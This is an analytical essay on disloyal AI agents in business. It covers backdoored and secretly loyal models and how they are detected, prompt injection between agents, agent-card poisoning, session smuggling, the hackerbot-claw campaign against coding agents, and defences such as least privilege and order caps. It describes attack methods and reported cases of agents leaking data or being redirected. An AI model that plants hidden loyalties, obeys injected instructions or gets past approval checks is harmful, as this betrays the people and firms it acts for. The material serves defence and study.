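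The planted aim might also turn out differently from what its author wanted. The same essay cites an experiment in which models trained on insecure code came to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. A supplier that wanted an agent to slightly prefer its bearings might get one that behaves strangely in general, which the pump maker would soon notice. One of Lamerton and Roger's models, trained by a simpler method, had a milder form of this problem. It showed its loyalty in 19 per cent of conversations about the wrong politicians, mostly politicians similar to the intended one.

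The essay overestimates attackers when it concludes that there is little evidence that this will hold them back. It bases this on the main models in that experiment behaving as intended, but those models often failed to help the politician they were meant to favour, though they rarely helped the wrong one. An automated auditor that knew all about the loyalty held its own conversations with them and brought out the behaviour only 40 to 50 per cent of the time. Three further models, trained on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples, showed it in 3 of 300 audits, although most of those auditors knew less. Lamerton and Roger think that an attacker with more resources could close this gap.

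Others doubt that a secret loyalty is worth planting yet. *Secretly loyal AIs*, from October 2025, argued that planting one in Claude 4 Opus would gain an actor nothing valuable, because the model wasn't intelligent enough to use it. *AI Integrity* agreed in 2026 that models could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf. These judgements are about coups and other ambitious plots. But an agent would need very little intelligence to prefer one bearing supplier's quotations, which would gain that supplier 40 cents a bearing.

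### What detection methods find

A tester who has a model's weights can run the model privately, observe its internal calculations and compare it with other models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads the trigger from the weights without running the model. Pallakonda and colleagues tried several ways to catch their own agent. One was to make the model choose its words more randomly, which sometimes brought out the hidden action without the trigger.

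| Method | What the tester needs | Result | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner (Microsoft) | Weights | Found 36 of 41 poisoned models, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones | 270 million to 14 billion parameters |
| Reading the weights (Khilar) | Weights | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium |
| More random output (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Weights and a way to recognise the harmful action | Harmful action on 2 to 4 per cent of ordinary requests, never from a clean model | 4 and 8 billion parameters |
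| Comparison with a clean twin (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Weights, the original model and the training recipe | Poisoned model had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original | 4 and 8 billion parameters |
| Safety and factuality benchmarks (Pallakonda and colleagues) | A clean twin to compare scores with | Could not tell poisoned from clean models | 4 and 8 billion parameters |

These results are encouraging for simple backdoors, but the tests are small. The Microsoft scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a one-in-eighteen chance of doing the same. Its success rate applies to backdoors with a fixed output. On six models that wrote insecure code, where the output varies more, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM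 Agent Systems* warns that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. Khilar's test models are tiny by current standards, and his fixed rule failed on eight models that he had trained to resist it, although traces of the trigger remained in their weights.

Some methods give useful hints without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked similar strings, such as "deploy", highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would help an auditor decide where to look. Other researchers have trained simple detectors, called linear probes, on a model's internal calculations. In controlled tests, the probes detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, scoring above 99 per cent on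 a scale where guessing scores 50. Lamerton and Roger regard it as an open question whether probes would work on models trained to resist detection.

In all these tests, the researchers were looking for backdoors that they or their colleagues had planted. Lamerton and Roger examined their models only from the outside, so their work doesn't show whether methods that use the weights would find a secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* suggests that it may be hard for such methods to distinguish a model that serves a company from one that just knows a lot about it.

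Developers can also look for poison in the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each data set were. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When one thirty-second was poisoned, 1 of the 3 with the highest rating was. They call this reliable because one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. But the first sample would have contained about 12 poisoned conversations, so more than half probably did not get the highest rating. These conversations also encouraged political violence, which is much easier to spot than unearned praise for a bearing.

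### What a buyer can learn without the weights

Most firms that use a leading commercial model never receive its weights or training data. A firm that downloads an open-weight model gets the weights but may not know everyone who has changed them. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that other people quickly repackage released models in compressed versions for ordinary computers, and that any of these people could add a backdoor. A repackaged copy may therefore be unsafe even if the original publisher is trustworthy.

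Questioning a model is a poor way to find a hidden loyalty. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning their models, and none exposed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favoured. Knowing only the circumstances that triggered it didn't help. Even when the auditor knew the politician, direct questions worked only 10 to 17 per cent of the time with the three main models. Questioning can also raise false suspicion. With full knowledge of the loyalty, the automated auditor recorded loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations with the smallest model before that model was trained to be loyal.

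A firm can do better by comparing how the model treats different names. The pump maker could give the agent the same quotations several times, swapping the suppliers' names. If the agent's choice follows a name instead of the price and delivery date, the firm has found a preference, though not necessarily a planted one. In a similar comparison by Lamerton and Roger, auditors who knew the loyalty in full elicited it 18 per cent of the time for the politician the model was loyal to and 4 to 8 per cent for four others.

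The comparison works only in the circumstances that trigger the loyalty, and the buyer has to guess what those are. With 12 suppliers, 50 possible circumstances and 20 trials of each combination, the pump maker would need 12,000 trials. Software could run that many for a purchasing decision because a computer can check which supplier the agent chose. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical for the long conversations in their own audits.

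*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends giving the same problem to models from several developers, because one attacker is unlikely to have corrupted them all. Honest models will sometimes disagree about which quotation is best, so one disagreement is weak evidence of tampering. If one model chose the same supplier in most of the close cases and the others didn't, the pump maker would have good reason to investigate.

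The buyer can also check each action before the harness carries it out. Pallakonda and colleagues used a small program to flag suspicious tool requests and a second language model to decide whether the user's task justified them. The check caught every attempt to steal credentials and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate requests. At that rate, an agent making 200 legitimate requests a day would cause three or four false alarms. But every attempted theft used the same command, so the result doesn't show how many other kinds the check would catch. It also wouldn't catch a purchasing agent that places a permitted order with the wrong supplier.

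A rival could also corrupt the program that checks the agent, so that program should come from a different source than the agent. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter.

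## Rival agents dealing with each other

Besides using a poisoned email or a secretly trained model, which need no conversation, a rival can send its own agent to talk to the victim's agent and adjust to each reply. The student who imagined the double agent expected such encounters to make the Internet a place for intelligence and counterintelligence. Most knowledge about these encounters comes from experiments, but there are several first-hand accounts of a real campaign on GitHub in early 2026.

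Suppose that a bearing supplier uses a selling agent. The pump maker wants 1,000 bearings, the fair price is $8.00, and the firm has told its purchasing agent to pay no more than $9.00. The selling agent could seek three things:

- *Secrets.* If it learns the limit, it can refuse anything below $8.95, which costs the pump maker $950 more than the fair price.
- *A worse decision.* It can claim that another buyer will take the stock within the hour. If the purchasing agent accepts $8.40 without waiting for other quotations, the firm overpays by $400.
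- *Control.* It can use prompt injection to make the purchasing agent order another 1,000 bearings or forward the firm's mail.

Human salespeople also try to learn the most a buyer will pay and to rush the decision, and buyers expect it. A selling agent can keep rephrasing a question for as long as the purchasing agent keeps answering. It is worse if the selling agent takes control of the purchasing agent, because the damage can extend to everything the purchasing agent has access to.

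### Agents that reveal too much

Agents built on language models often give away more than a request needs, even when nobody is attacking them. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured this in 1,488 conversations between two agents. One agent, the keeper, held sensitive information, and the other, the seeker, asked for help with a task that required only part of it. In one scenario, a project manager's agent needs the team's total pay for a budget. An answer of "$50,000 a month" is enough, so a keeper that also gives each person's name and salary reveals too much.

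The researchers set the keeper's trust in the seeker to low, default or high. They used 19 scenarios from an office, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony. With one piece of connecting software, AgentScope, the keeper revealed too much in the following shares of conversations:

| Keeper's model | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
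| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The trust setting also changed how strictly the keeper guarded its information and how much detail it gave, so part of the rise from left to right comes from the design itself. The seeker also never had to earn trust. The default column is more useful to a firm because the keeper revealed too much in 22 to 42 per cent of those conversations, even though the two agents were supposed to be colleagues.

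The connecting software also mattered. At low trust, DeepSeek revealed too much 12 per cent of the time with AgentScope but 38 per cent of the time with AutoGen, a competing product. A firm that chooses a model because it reveals less could therefore lose much of the benefit by running it with the wrong software.

Xu and colleagues argue that firms face a trade-off, because trust also makes agents better at their tasks. Their evidence for this benefit is doubtful, because the success rates they report for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to the rates at which it revealed too much.

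Unexpected or urgent requests led to excessive disclosure 41 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for impersonation attempts, which were easier to recognise. The comparison is rough because the requests came from different scenarios, but it suggests that a selling agent would do better to ask an ordinary question urgently ("I can hold this price for ten minutes, so what would your buyer approve?") than to pose as the pump maker's finance director. A friendly opening might also help, since Buyl and colleagues found that small talk made models easier to persuade, but neither study tested whether it makes them disclose too much.

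The researchers tried two defences. One divided the sensitive information among several keepers, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. The other added a guardian agent that checked replies before the keeper sent them. At high trust, dividing the information reduced Llama-3-8B's rate from 71 to 38 per cent and DeepSeek's from 50 to 39 per cent. The guardian reduced them to 36 and 40 per cent. With either defence, the pump maker's agent would still reveal too much in more than a third of such conversations.

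The pump maker could keep the $9.00 limit in ordinary software that only accepts or rejects each price the purchasing agent proposes. The purchasing agent couldn't reveal the limit because it wouldn't have it, so a selling agent would have to work it out from the purchasing agent's behaviour.

### What a series of offers reveals

That may be easy if the agent bargains by a fixed rule. Suppose it starts at $7.00 and each new offer closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to its limit. If its first three offers are *a*, *b* and *c*, the limit is

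(*b*² − *ac*)/(2*b* − *a* − *c*).

Offers of $7.00, $8.00 and $8.50 give a limit of exactly $9.00. The selling agent only has to know that the buying agent uses a fixed fraction, not what the fraction is.

*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) proposes randomised policies against this sort of inference. In the example, a small random change is surprisingly effective. If the third offer is $8.40 instead of $8.50, the formula gives $8.67, and if it is $8.60, the result is $9.50. But the randomness sometimes makes the pump maker concede ten cents more than it needed to. The protection also weakens over time if the pump maker keeps the same limit for every negotiation, because the supplier can average the results.

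Bargaining normally involves some disclosure, and economists have worked out how it should happen. In screening, a supplier that doesn't know how many bearings a buyer needs can offer 1,000 at $8.40 each or 3,000 at $8.00 each, and learn from the choice. In signalling, a buyer proves something about itself by doing what a different buyer would find too costly. For example, a firm can support its claim to need few bearings by ordering even fewer than it would like, because a firm with a large need would lose too much by doing the same.

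*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) puts language-model agents with private information into supply-chain bargaining of this kind. In its benchmark theory, rational agents reach agreement within two rounds. In 24 of its experiments, the agents ran out of rounds without a deal. The agents could chat as well as exchange formal offers, but the main patterns persisted when they could send only structured offers. This is useful to a buyer, because a form with fields for price, quantity and delivery date leaves little room for flattery, questions about limits or hidden instructions. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests a related case, in which personal agents bargain for their owners under pressure over privacy and consent.

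### Steering a buyer's choice

A selling agent that learns nothing can still try to influence the buyer's decision. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulated market in which agents represented both customers and businesses. A customer might want a restaurant that served a certain dish and had live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, questioned their agents, received proposals and paid for one. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors.

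The researchers scored each purchase as

*VF* − *P*,

where *P* is the price and *V* is what the customer would gain from a suitable purchase, set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. If the average price is $11, a suitable meal for $10 scores 12 and an unsuitable one for $9 scores −9. An agent therefore has to ask questions, since the cheapest proposal may be worthless.

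When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score. When agents did their own searches and received 100 results instead of three, the total score fell by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, by 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and by 65.4 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

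Bansal and colleagues then compared honest business descriptions with ones that used five dishonest tactics: invented awards, invented customer reviews, scare stories about competitors, a simple planted instruction to choose the business, and a stronger instruction that described its competitors as closed or under investigation.

Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the stronger planted instruction had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Planted instructions often redirected all payments from GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to the dishonest business. The two small models also paid dishonest businesses more when those businesses only invented awards or reviews. A rival could exploit such an agent without any technical skill by lying in an advertisement.

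Every model, including those that resisted lies, strongly preferred the first proposal it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. A supplier could therefore beat a better offer without lying, just by answering faster. Even GPT-4.1, in the market where it compared offers most, chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

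The size of this preference doesn't show how much a buyer loses by it. In a companion test of whether agents favour businesses near the top of a list, the researchers used three identical businesses. If the proposals were identical too, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. Scores fell with longer lists, which suggests that the preference harms buyers, because an agent that contacts unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor proposal early. The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis. The pump maker could avoid the problem by having its harness hold all quotations until a deadline and then show them to the model together.

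The sellers in these markets also used fixed texts and did not learn from failure, so an adaptive selling agent could do more than the experiment shows. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest buying agents are probably harder to defeat with planted instructions than the ones tested.

### How a corrupted message travels between agents

A selling agent might succeed more easily through a third agent that the purchasing agent already trusts. Firms increasingly connect agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google announced in 2025. Under A2A, each agent publishes an agent card describing what it can do and how to reach it. An agent with a task to delegate reads the cards and chooses another agent to do it.

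A rival can lie on its agent's card. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* tested this with a small set of dummy agents and an agent that assigned them tasks according to their cards. A rogue agent could describe itself so that the assigning agent would pick it for every task and send it the user's sensitive data. It could also return false results for others to act on. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) shows that a card can contain instructions that the assigning agent's model then follows. Both are demonstrations by security vendors. They show that the method works on agents that put the full card into the model's input, but they don't show how many firms' agents do so.

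A rogue agent can question the agent that hired it. In 2025 Unit 42 demonstrated this attack, which it calls agent session smuggling, using a financial assistant that could buy shares and a malicious research assistant. The user asked the financial assistant for news about the AI market, and it passed the request to the research assistant. Before answering, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant's replies revealed its standing instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. The research assistant then delivered the news summary as expected.

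In a second demonstration, the research assistant added extra "requirements" to the job, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that its user had never asked for. The developer could see these exchanges on screen, but an ordinary customer would probably have seen only the summary.

The research assistant could adjust each message to the victim's last reply, which a planted email cannot do. It extracted secrets in the first demonstration and took control of the victim in the second. The secrets helped it take control, because an attacker who knows the victim's tools knows what to ask for. Unit 42 had not seen the technique used outside its own tests. It found no fault in A2A itself, and considers the risk lower where one administrator runs all the agents.

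A corrupted message can also go further than the agent that first receives it. Suppose the pump maker has a separate payment agent:

1. The selling agent tells the outside adviser that a bearing manufacturer has changed its bank account.
2. The adviser includes this in its weekly report to the purchasing agent.
3. The purchasing agent asks the payment agent to update the manufacturer's details.
4. The payment agent receives a routine request from a colleague and sends the next payment to the rival.

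Only the selling agent is disloyal, but each agent restates the message in its own words, so the payment agent can't tell that the claim came from a seller. Signed agent cards, which Unit 42 recommends, wouldn't expose the false claim because they have the same limit as Telescript's verified names.

If each of the three honest agents had an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting the message, it would get past all three about 51 per cent of the time. But if all three run on the same model, they may accept it for the same reason, and the chance could be close to 80 per cent, so a chain of similar agents can provide much less checking than a chain of independent ones.

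### The hackerbot-claw campaign

On 20 February 2026 someone created a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Within days it was attacking well-known open-source projects. Robinson (2026) issued a high-severity warning about it on 1 March in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*. Sharma (2026) describes attacks on seven projects in *hackerbot-claw*. Most of the attacks targeted ordinary scripts that ran a stranger's code with the project's own permissions, not other agents.

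The project ambient-code differed in using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to review proposed changes. The reviewer read a file of project instructions before starting. On 28 February hackerbot-claw proposed a change that replaced this file with instructions to vandalise the project's front page, save the result and post a comment approving the change. The reviewer, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused and warned the maintainers. Twelve minutes later hackerbot-claw tried again with instructions that looked like routine review guidelines, and the reviewer refused those too.

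The project had also limited the reviewer's tools to reading proposals and posting comments. Sharma notes that the reviewer couldn't have changed any files even if the attack had worked. But it could still have posted the false approval, and a busy maintainer might have believed it.

Datadog, a software monitoring company, reported two more attempts in *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper. Hackerbot-claw posted two false reports to a project where an agent based on Claude sorts incoming problems. The reports contained instructions for the agent to label every open report and, in the second attempt, to add the attacker to the list of people responsible for the code. The text also referred to some of the agent's defensive instructions, which the attacker had evidently studied. The agent identified both attempts and carried on with its work.

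An ordinary script at Datadog did worse because it ran hackerbot-claw's code, which added a harmless file change on a separate branch. Company-wide rules stopped the attacker from altering the main code, and Hamsen and colleagues found that no secrets had leaked.

The agents refused all four known attempts to redirect them. This is encouraging, but even if each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, all four would fail about one time in 16. Two of the attempts openly told the agent to ignore its previous instructions, which is among the easiest attacks to recognise. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7 per cent chance of subverting Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7 per cent chance with Sonnet 4.5. For the smaller Haiku 4.5, the chance is 58.4 per cent after only ten attempts.

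The most serious attack targeted a different set of agents. After stealing a credential from Trivy, a widely used security scanner, the attacker deleted years of releases and published a malicious extension for a popular code editor under the name of Trivy's owner. Cohen (2026) found in *Hackerbot-Claw* that the extension looked for five coding agents on each developer's computer and started them with their approval checks switched off. It then gave them a text of about 2,000 words that presented the theft of passwords and keys as a legal investigation. A later version told the agents to publish what they found from the developer's own GitHub account. Cohen found no such publications, but the first version allowed other routes that would have left no public trace, so the number of agents that obeyed is unknown.

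### Who was on the other side

Sharma sees the campaign as the start of an era in which AI agents attack other AI agents. Cohen agrees that software did much of the work, since only 11 seconds passed between copying a project and submitting the first change to it. But he concludes that a person directed it. Somebody started ten of the account's 69 automated runs by hand, in four working sessions. Half an hour after the Trivy theft, somebody made the account update its public profile less often, which would attract less attention. His explanation fits the evidence better than full autonomy, although a carefully written program could have done the same things.

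It is also uncertain whether a rival existed. The account asked for cryptocurrency donations and received none, and its message on Trivy's front page claimed to have protected the project by revoking the stolen credential. That claim is hard to reconcile with the malicious extension. The two sides also never conversed. The attacker left text, the defending agent refused it, and the attacker rewrote it, which was closer to repeated prompt injection than to the exchange between Unit 42's two assistants.

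AI-run espionage against human organisations is a separate matter. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of a spying campaign against companies and government agencies. The campaign shows that an agent can spy, but the victims had not delegated anything to that agent, and the reported method was to break into their computer systems, not to deceive agents acting for them.

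### Traps for attacking agents

Attacking agents read outside text too, so a defender can deceive them in the same way. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built Mantis, which runs decoys beside a firm's real services, such as a file server that admits anyone or a login page with an obvious flaw. When an attacking agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis plants instructions in the reply and hides them from human readers with formatting codes.

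Mantis waits for the break-in for two reasons. A visitor that exploits a flaw has shown hostile intent, so honest visitors are unlikely to receive the instructions. The researchers also observed that an agent was easier to redirect once it seemed to be making progress.

The planted text is meant either to keep the attacking agent busy with endless pointless steps, which delays it and increases its owner's bill for the language model, or to make the agent open its own computer to the defender. Pasquini and colleagues report that Mantis was more than 95 per cent effective against agents running on GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5.

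Those models are from 2024, and the defence depends on the weakness that developers have since worked hardest to remove. The training that helped ambient-code's reviewer refuse a planted instruction would also help an attacker's agent refuse one from Mantis. Wasting an attacker's time is worthwhile even if it works only occasionally, because the defender loses little when it fails. Breaking into the attacking computer is much riskier. It raises legal problems, which is why the researchers kept their tests in isolated environments, and the computer may belong to another victim whose agent the attacker has turned.

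The pump maker could use a gentler deception against an inquisitive selling agent. If ordinary software holds the real $9.00 limit, the firm can give its purchasing agent a slightly different false limit for each supplier, such as $8.13 for one and $8.17 for another. If the first supplier's price suddenly settles at $8.12, that supplier has probably learned its figure. Like the false messages in the model of the listening spy, the trick has a drawback, because a supplier that can't sell below $8.20 may believe the false limit and walk away.

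## Limiting what a disloyal agent can cost

A purchasing agent that has placed good orders for a year may be loyal, or it may serve a rival that is waiting for a larger order. The pump maker can't tell which from the agent's record, and may not be able to tell by testing the model, but it can still limit how much a disloyal agent could take.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives another reason why trust in AI agents should begin with limits on their authority. A human buyer who cheats the firm can lose a job or go to prison, which helps keep buyers honest. An AI agent has no such stake, and the consequences of its actions fall on the people and organisations around it. The company behind a planted agent does have something to lose, though, if it has paying customers, and the pump maker can use that.

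### How much to put at stake

In Sobel's model, an enemy lies when it gains more by lying now than by staying trusted. This suggests that the pump maker should keep what a rival could gain from one betrayal below what the rival could gain by staying trusted.

Suppose the company behind the adviser agent makes a profit of *f* a week from honest service. The chance that the relationship lasts from one week to the next is *d*, and the chance that the pump maker detects a betrayal and dismisses the adviser is *p*. Honest service from next week onwards is worth *df*/(1 − *d*), so a betrayal that gains *g* doesn't pay if

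*g* < *p* × *df*/(1 − *d*).

If *f* is $50 and *d* is 0.9, future honest service is worth $450. Suppose, as before, that a lie moves 5 per cent of an order's value to the rival. The largest order on which lying doesn't pay then depends on the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Most the rival can safely be able to gain | Cap on orders |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $450 | $9,000 |
| 50% | $225 | $4,500 |
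| 25% | $112.50 | $2,250 |
| 10% | $45 | $900 |

The firm's limit of $10,000 an order is too high even if it catches every lie. The cap should also apply to the week's orders combined, since a rival can repeat a trick until the Friday review. The lower rows are more realistic because a bearing priced 40 cents too high is easy to miss. If these caps are too tight to be useful, the firm can reduce the share of an order that a lie can affect, improve its chance of detecting one, or raise the penalty for getting caught.

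The rule only works on a rival that profits from honest service. An outsider who hides instructions in an email has no future income from the firm to lose, so a cap won't deter them, though it will limit what they take. The owner of a mail tool that secretly copies messages, by contrast, has much to gain from continued trust, so they will avoid doing anything conspicuous but will go on reading the mail.

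A cap on order value also fails when the rival wants damage instead of profit. A competing pump maker gains little from a 5 per cent overcharge, but it might gain $100,000 if sabotaging an order for only $8,400 of bearings stopped the firm's production before an important delivery. The firm therefore has to limit its own loss directly, for example by holding enough bearings to last until a replacement order arrives.

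Finally, some decisions are too large for the rule. A lie about the $400,000 contract gains $20,000, so even if detection were certain, the adviser would need to earn over $2,200 a week from honest service. The firm could split the contract into fifty orders of $8,000, but if that forfeited a 6 per cent volume discount, it would lose $24,000 to avoid losing $20,000. The firm would do better to have a person decide, with advice from more than one source.

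### Access for one task at a time

Under least privilege, an agent has only the access that its present task needs. Unit 42 considers this the only defence that works with certainty, because the agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, whatever its model decides. For example, an agent that reads email to prepare for meetings has no need to send any. The pump maker could divide its purchasing agent's work like this:

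| Task | Access during the task |
|---|---|
| Check stock | Read stock levels |
| Compare quotations | Read mail from approved suppliers |
| Place an order | Order from approved suppliers, for delivery to the firm's own address, within the weekly cap |

These limits would stop the agent from redirecting a delivery or sending out a competitor's quotation, but not from choosing the $8.40 bearing over the $8.00 one. The firm could reduce that loss by making the ordering tool refuse any price more than 2 per cent above a benchmark from a separate source. A lie could then add at most 2 per cent to an order's price, so if detection were certain, the cap could rise from $9,000 to $22,500. But when market prices jumped, a person would have to approve honest orders that the tool had refused.

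Deciding what access an agent needs is harder when nobody can predict its work. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, lists this as an open question. If the agent can request more access as it works, a rival that subverts it can make it request too much, so something other than the agent has to judge the request.

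Credentials that expire limit the harm from theft. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a scheme in which a digital credential specifies the responsible person, the agent, the permission, and when the permission starts and ends. The owner can also revoke it early. When Cline's maintainers deleted the wrong token in February 2026, the stolen one still worked eight days later. A one-hour token would probably have been useless by then. Expiry does much less against a planted agent, because the firm gives it a new credential with each task.

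Irreversible actions need stricter limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, contrasts irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade or sending an external email, with reversible ones, such as drafting an email. The pump maker could require a person's approval before the agent changes a supplier's bank details. It could also make some actions reversible by holding outgoing mail for an hour or ordering only from suppliers that accept cancellations until the next day.

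Tomašev and colleagues also propose delegating a task only if somebody can check the result precisely, and dividing it further if nobody can. For example, "choose a supplier" can't be checked precisely, but parts of it can, such as "collect three quotations" and "calculate the delivered price of each". The human buyer is then left with a smaller judgement about quality. The framework is a proposal, so it doesn't show how much disloyalty dividing tasks this way would prevent.

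### Meta's Rule of Two

Simon Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta" in agents that can read private data, read untrusted content and communicate with outsiders. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
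- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the firm needs another reliable check.

The purchasing agent has all three, because it reads suppliers' mail, knows what the firm pays and places orders. The firm could remove any one of them. It could accept quotations only through a form with fields for numbers, so that hostile text never reached the model. It could request quotations through a separate agent that doesn't know what the firm pays. Or it could let the agent read everything but only draft orders for the human buyer to place. CaMeL makes a similar separation within a single task by keeping outside text away from the model that plans.

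Meta designed the rule to limit prompt injection, and it works less well against a planted agent. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that works on sensitive systems but reads only trusted material. Suppose that agent's model had a backdoor like the one that stole credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. The backdoor would need no hostile input, and the rule would still allow the agent the access and tools to do damage. A firm that doubts its model should therefore restrict what the agent can reach or do, since vetting what it reads won't help.

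Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. If the human buyer places orders from the agent's drafts, a hostile email can still make an $8.40 bearing look like a bargain.

### Authorisation that others can check

Agents generally act with their user's credentials. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), points out that the other party then can't refuse requests that go beyond what the user delegated. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which specific actions someone has authorised.

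The framework in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) lets third parties automatically confirm that an agent has authority to act for its principal. Genasci Smith and colleagues want third parties to be able to verify the user's identity, who runs the agent and what it may do. Suppose the pump maker's credential covers bearings, delivered to its own factory, up to $9,000 a week. If a malicious router changed an order to $40,000, the supplier's software would reject it, even if the harness had not detected the change.

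This check relies on the supplier wanting to reject an unauthorised order. A supplier that had subverted the agent would accept it, though it could no longer claim to have thought the order was authorised. The credential also can't show whom an agent serves, since a turned agent keeps the same valid credential.

Standards for this are still at an early stage. Booth and colleagues consider extending existing ones, such as OAuth, which lets a program obtain limited access to an account without the user's password. They ask how an agent should prove its authority and how to link its actions to a person's approval. But the initial project covers agents inside organisations and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which a rival would send. Booth and colleagues' paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NCCoE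 summarises the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), and still invites more.

### A second adviser

A second opinion makes corrupt advice easier to detect. Suppose each adviser has a 5 per cent chance of giving corrupt advice about the $400,000 contract. If these chances are independent, the chance that two advisers both give corrupt advice is 0.05², or 0.25 per cent. Even then, the firm would see a disagreement if they served different rivals and recommended different suppliers.

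The benefit shrinks quickly if the advisers share something that a rival could corrupt. Let *c* be the chance that a shared component corrupts both, and *q* the chance that each adviser fails separately when it doesn't. Both fail with probability

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*².

In each row of the following table, either adviser alone still has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt:

| Chance that a shared component corrupts both | Chance that both are corrupt |
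|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 2.1% |
| 4% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% |

A 1 per cent chance of a shared failure makes it almost five times as likely that both advisers will be corrupted. If most of the danger comes from a component they share, the second adviser adds almost no protection.

Two advisers with different brand names may run on the same model, belong to the same parent company or send their requests through the same router. They may also read the same false report of a bearing shortage. The pump maker should ask both suppliers about their models, owners, routers and sources. An attested router would reduce the risk of sharing one. The pump maker can also compare the advisers' mistakes on old questions. If each is wrong on 20 of 200 questions, independent advisers would both be wrong on about two of them. If both are wrong on the same fifteen, they probably have something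 in common. This test won't find a shared backdoor that no old question triggers.

Tomašev and colleagues likewise warn that when a principal's agents are too similar, their failures become more correlated. Unit 42, however, advises firms to use only one brand of AI ecosystem, because that makes it easier to enforce the same security rules everywhere. The pump maker can largely follow both recommendations by running all the agents that act on its behalf in one ecosystem and buying advice on large decisions from a company outside it. The outside adviser needs only the facts of each decision, not tools or credentials.

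### Information planted to reveal a leak

A firm can use seeded information to detect an intermediary that only copies messages, which disagreement between advisers won't reveal. Seeded information is false or distinctive information that the firm places where only one party should see it. If it turns up elsewhere, the firm knows which channel to investigate. Examples include the false price limits for different suppliers and the planted credentials that researchers sent through API routers.

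The best seeds are those nobody has an honest reason to use. The pump maker could create an email address, mention it once in a message sent through its mail tool to another of its own accounts, and never use it again. Any message to that address from outside would show that someone had read the first one. A price is a weaker clue, because a supplier could match its false limit by chance. If honest bargaining were equally likely to end at any of 20 prices, this would happen one time in 20. Three matches in three negotiations, each with a new limit, would happen by chance only one time in 8,000.

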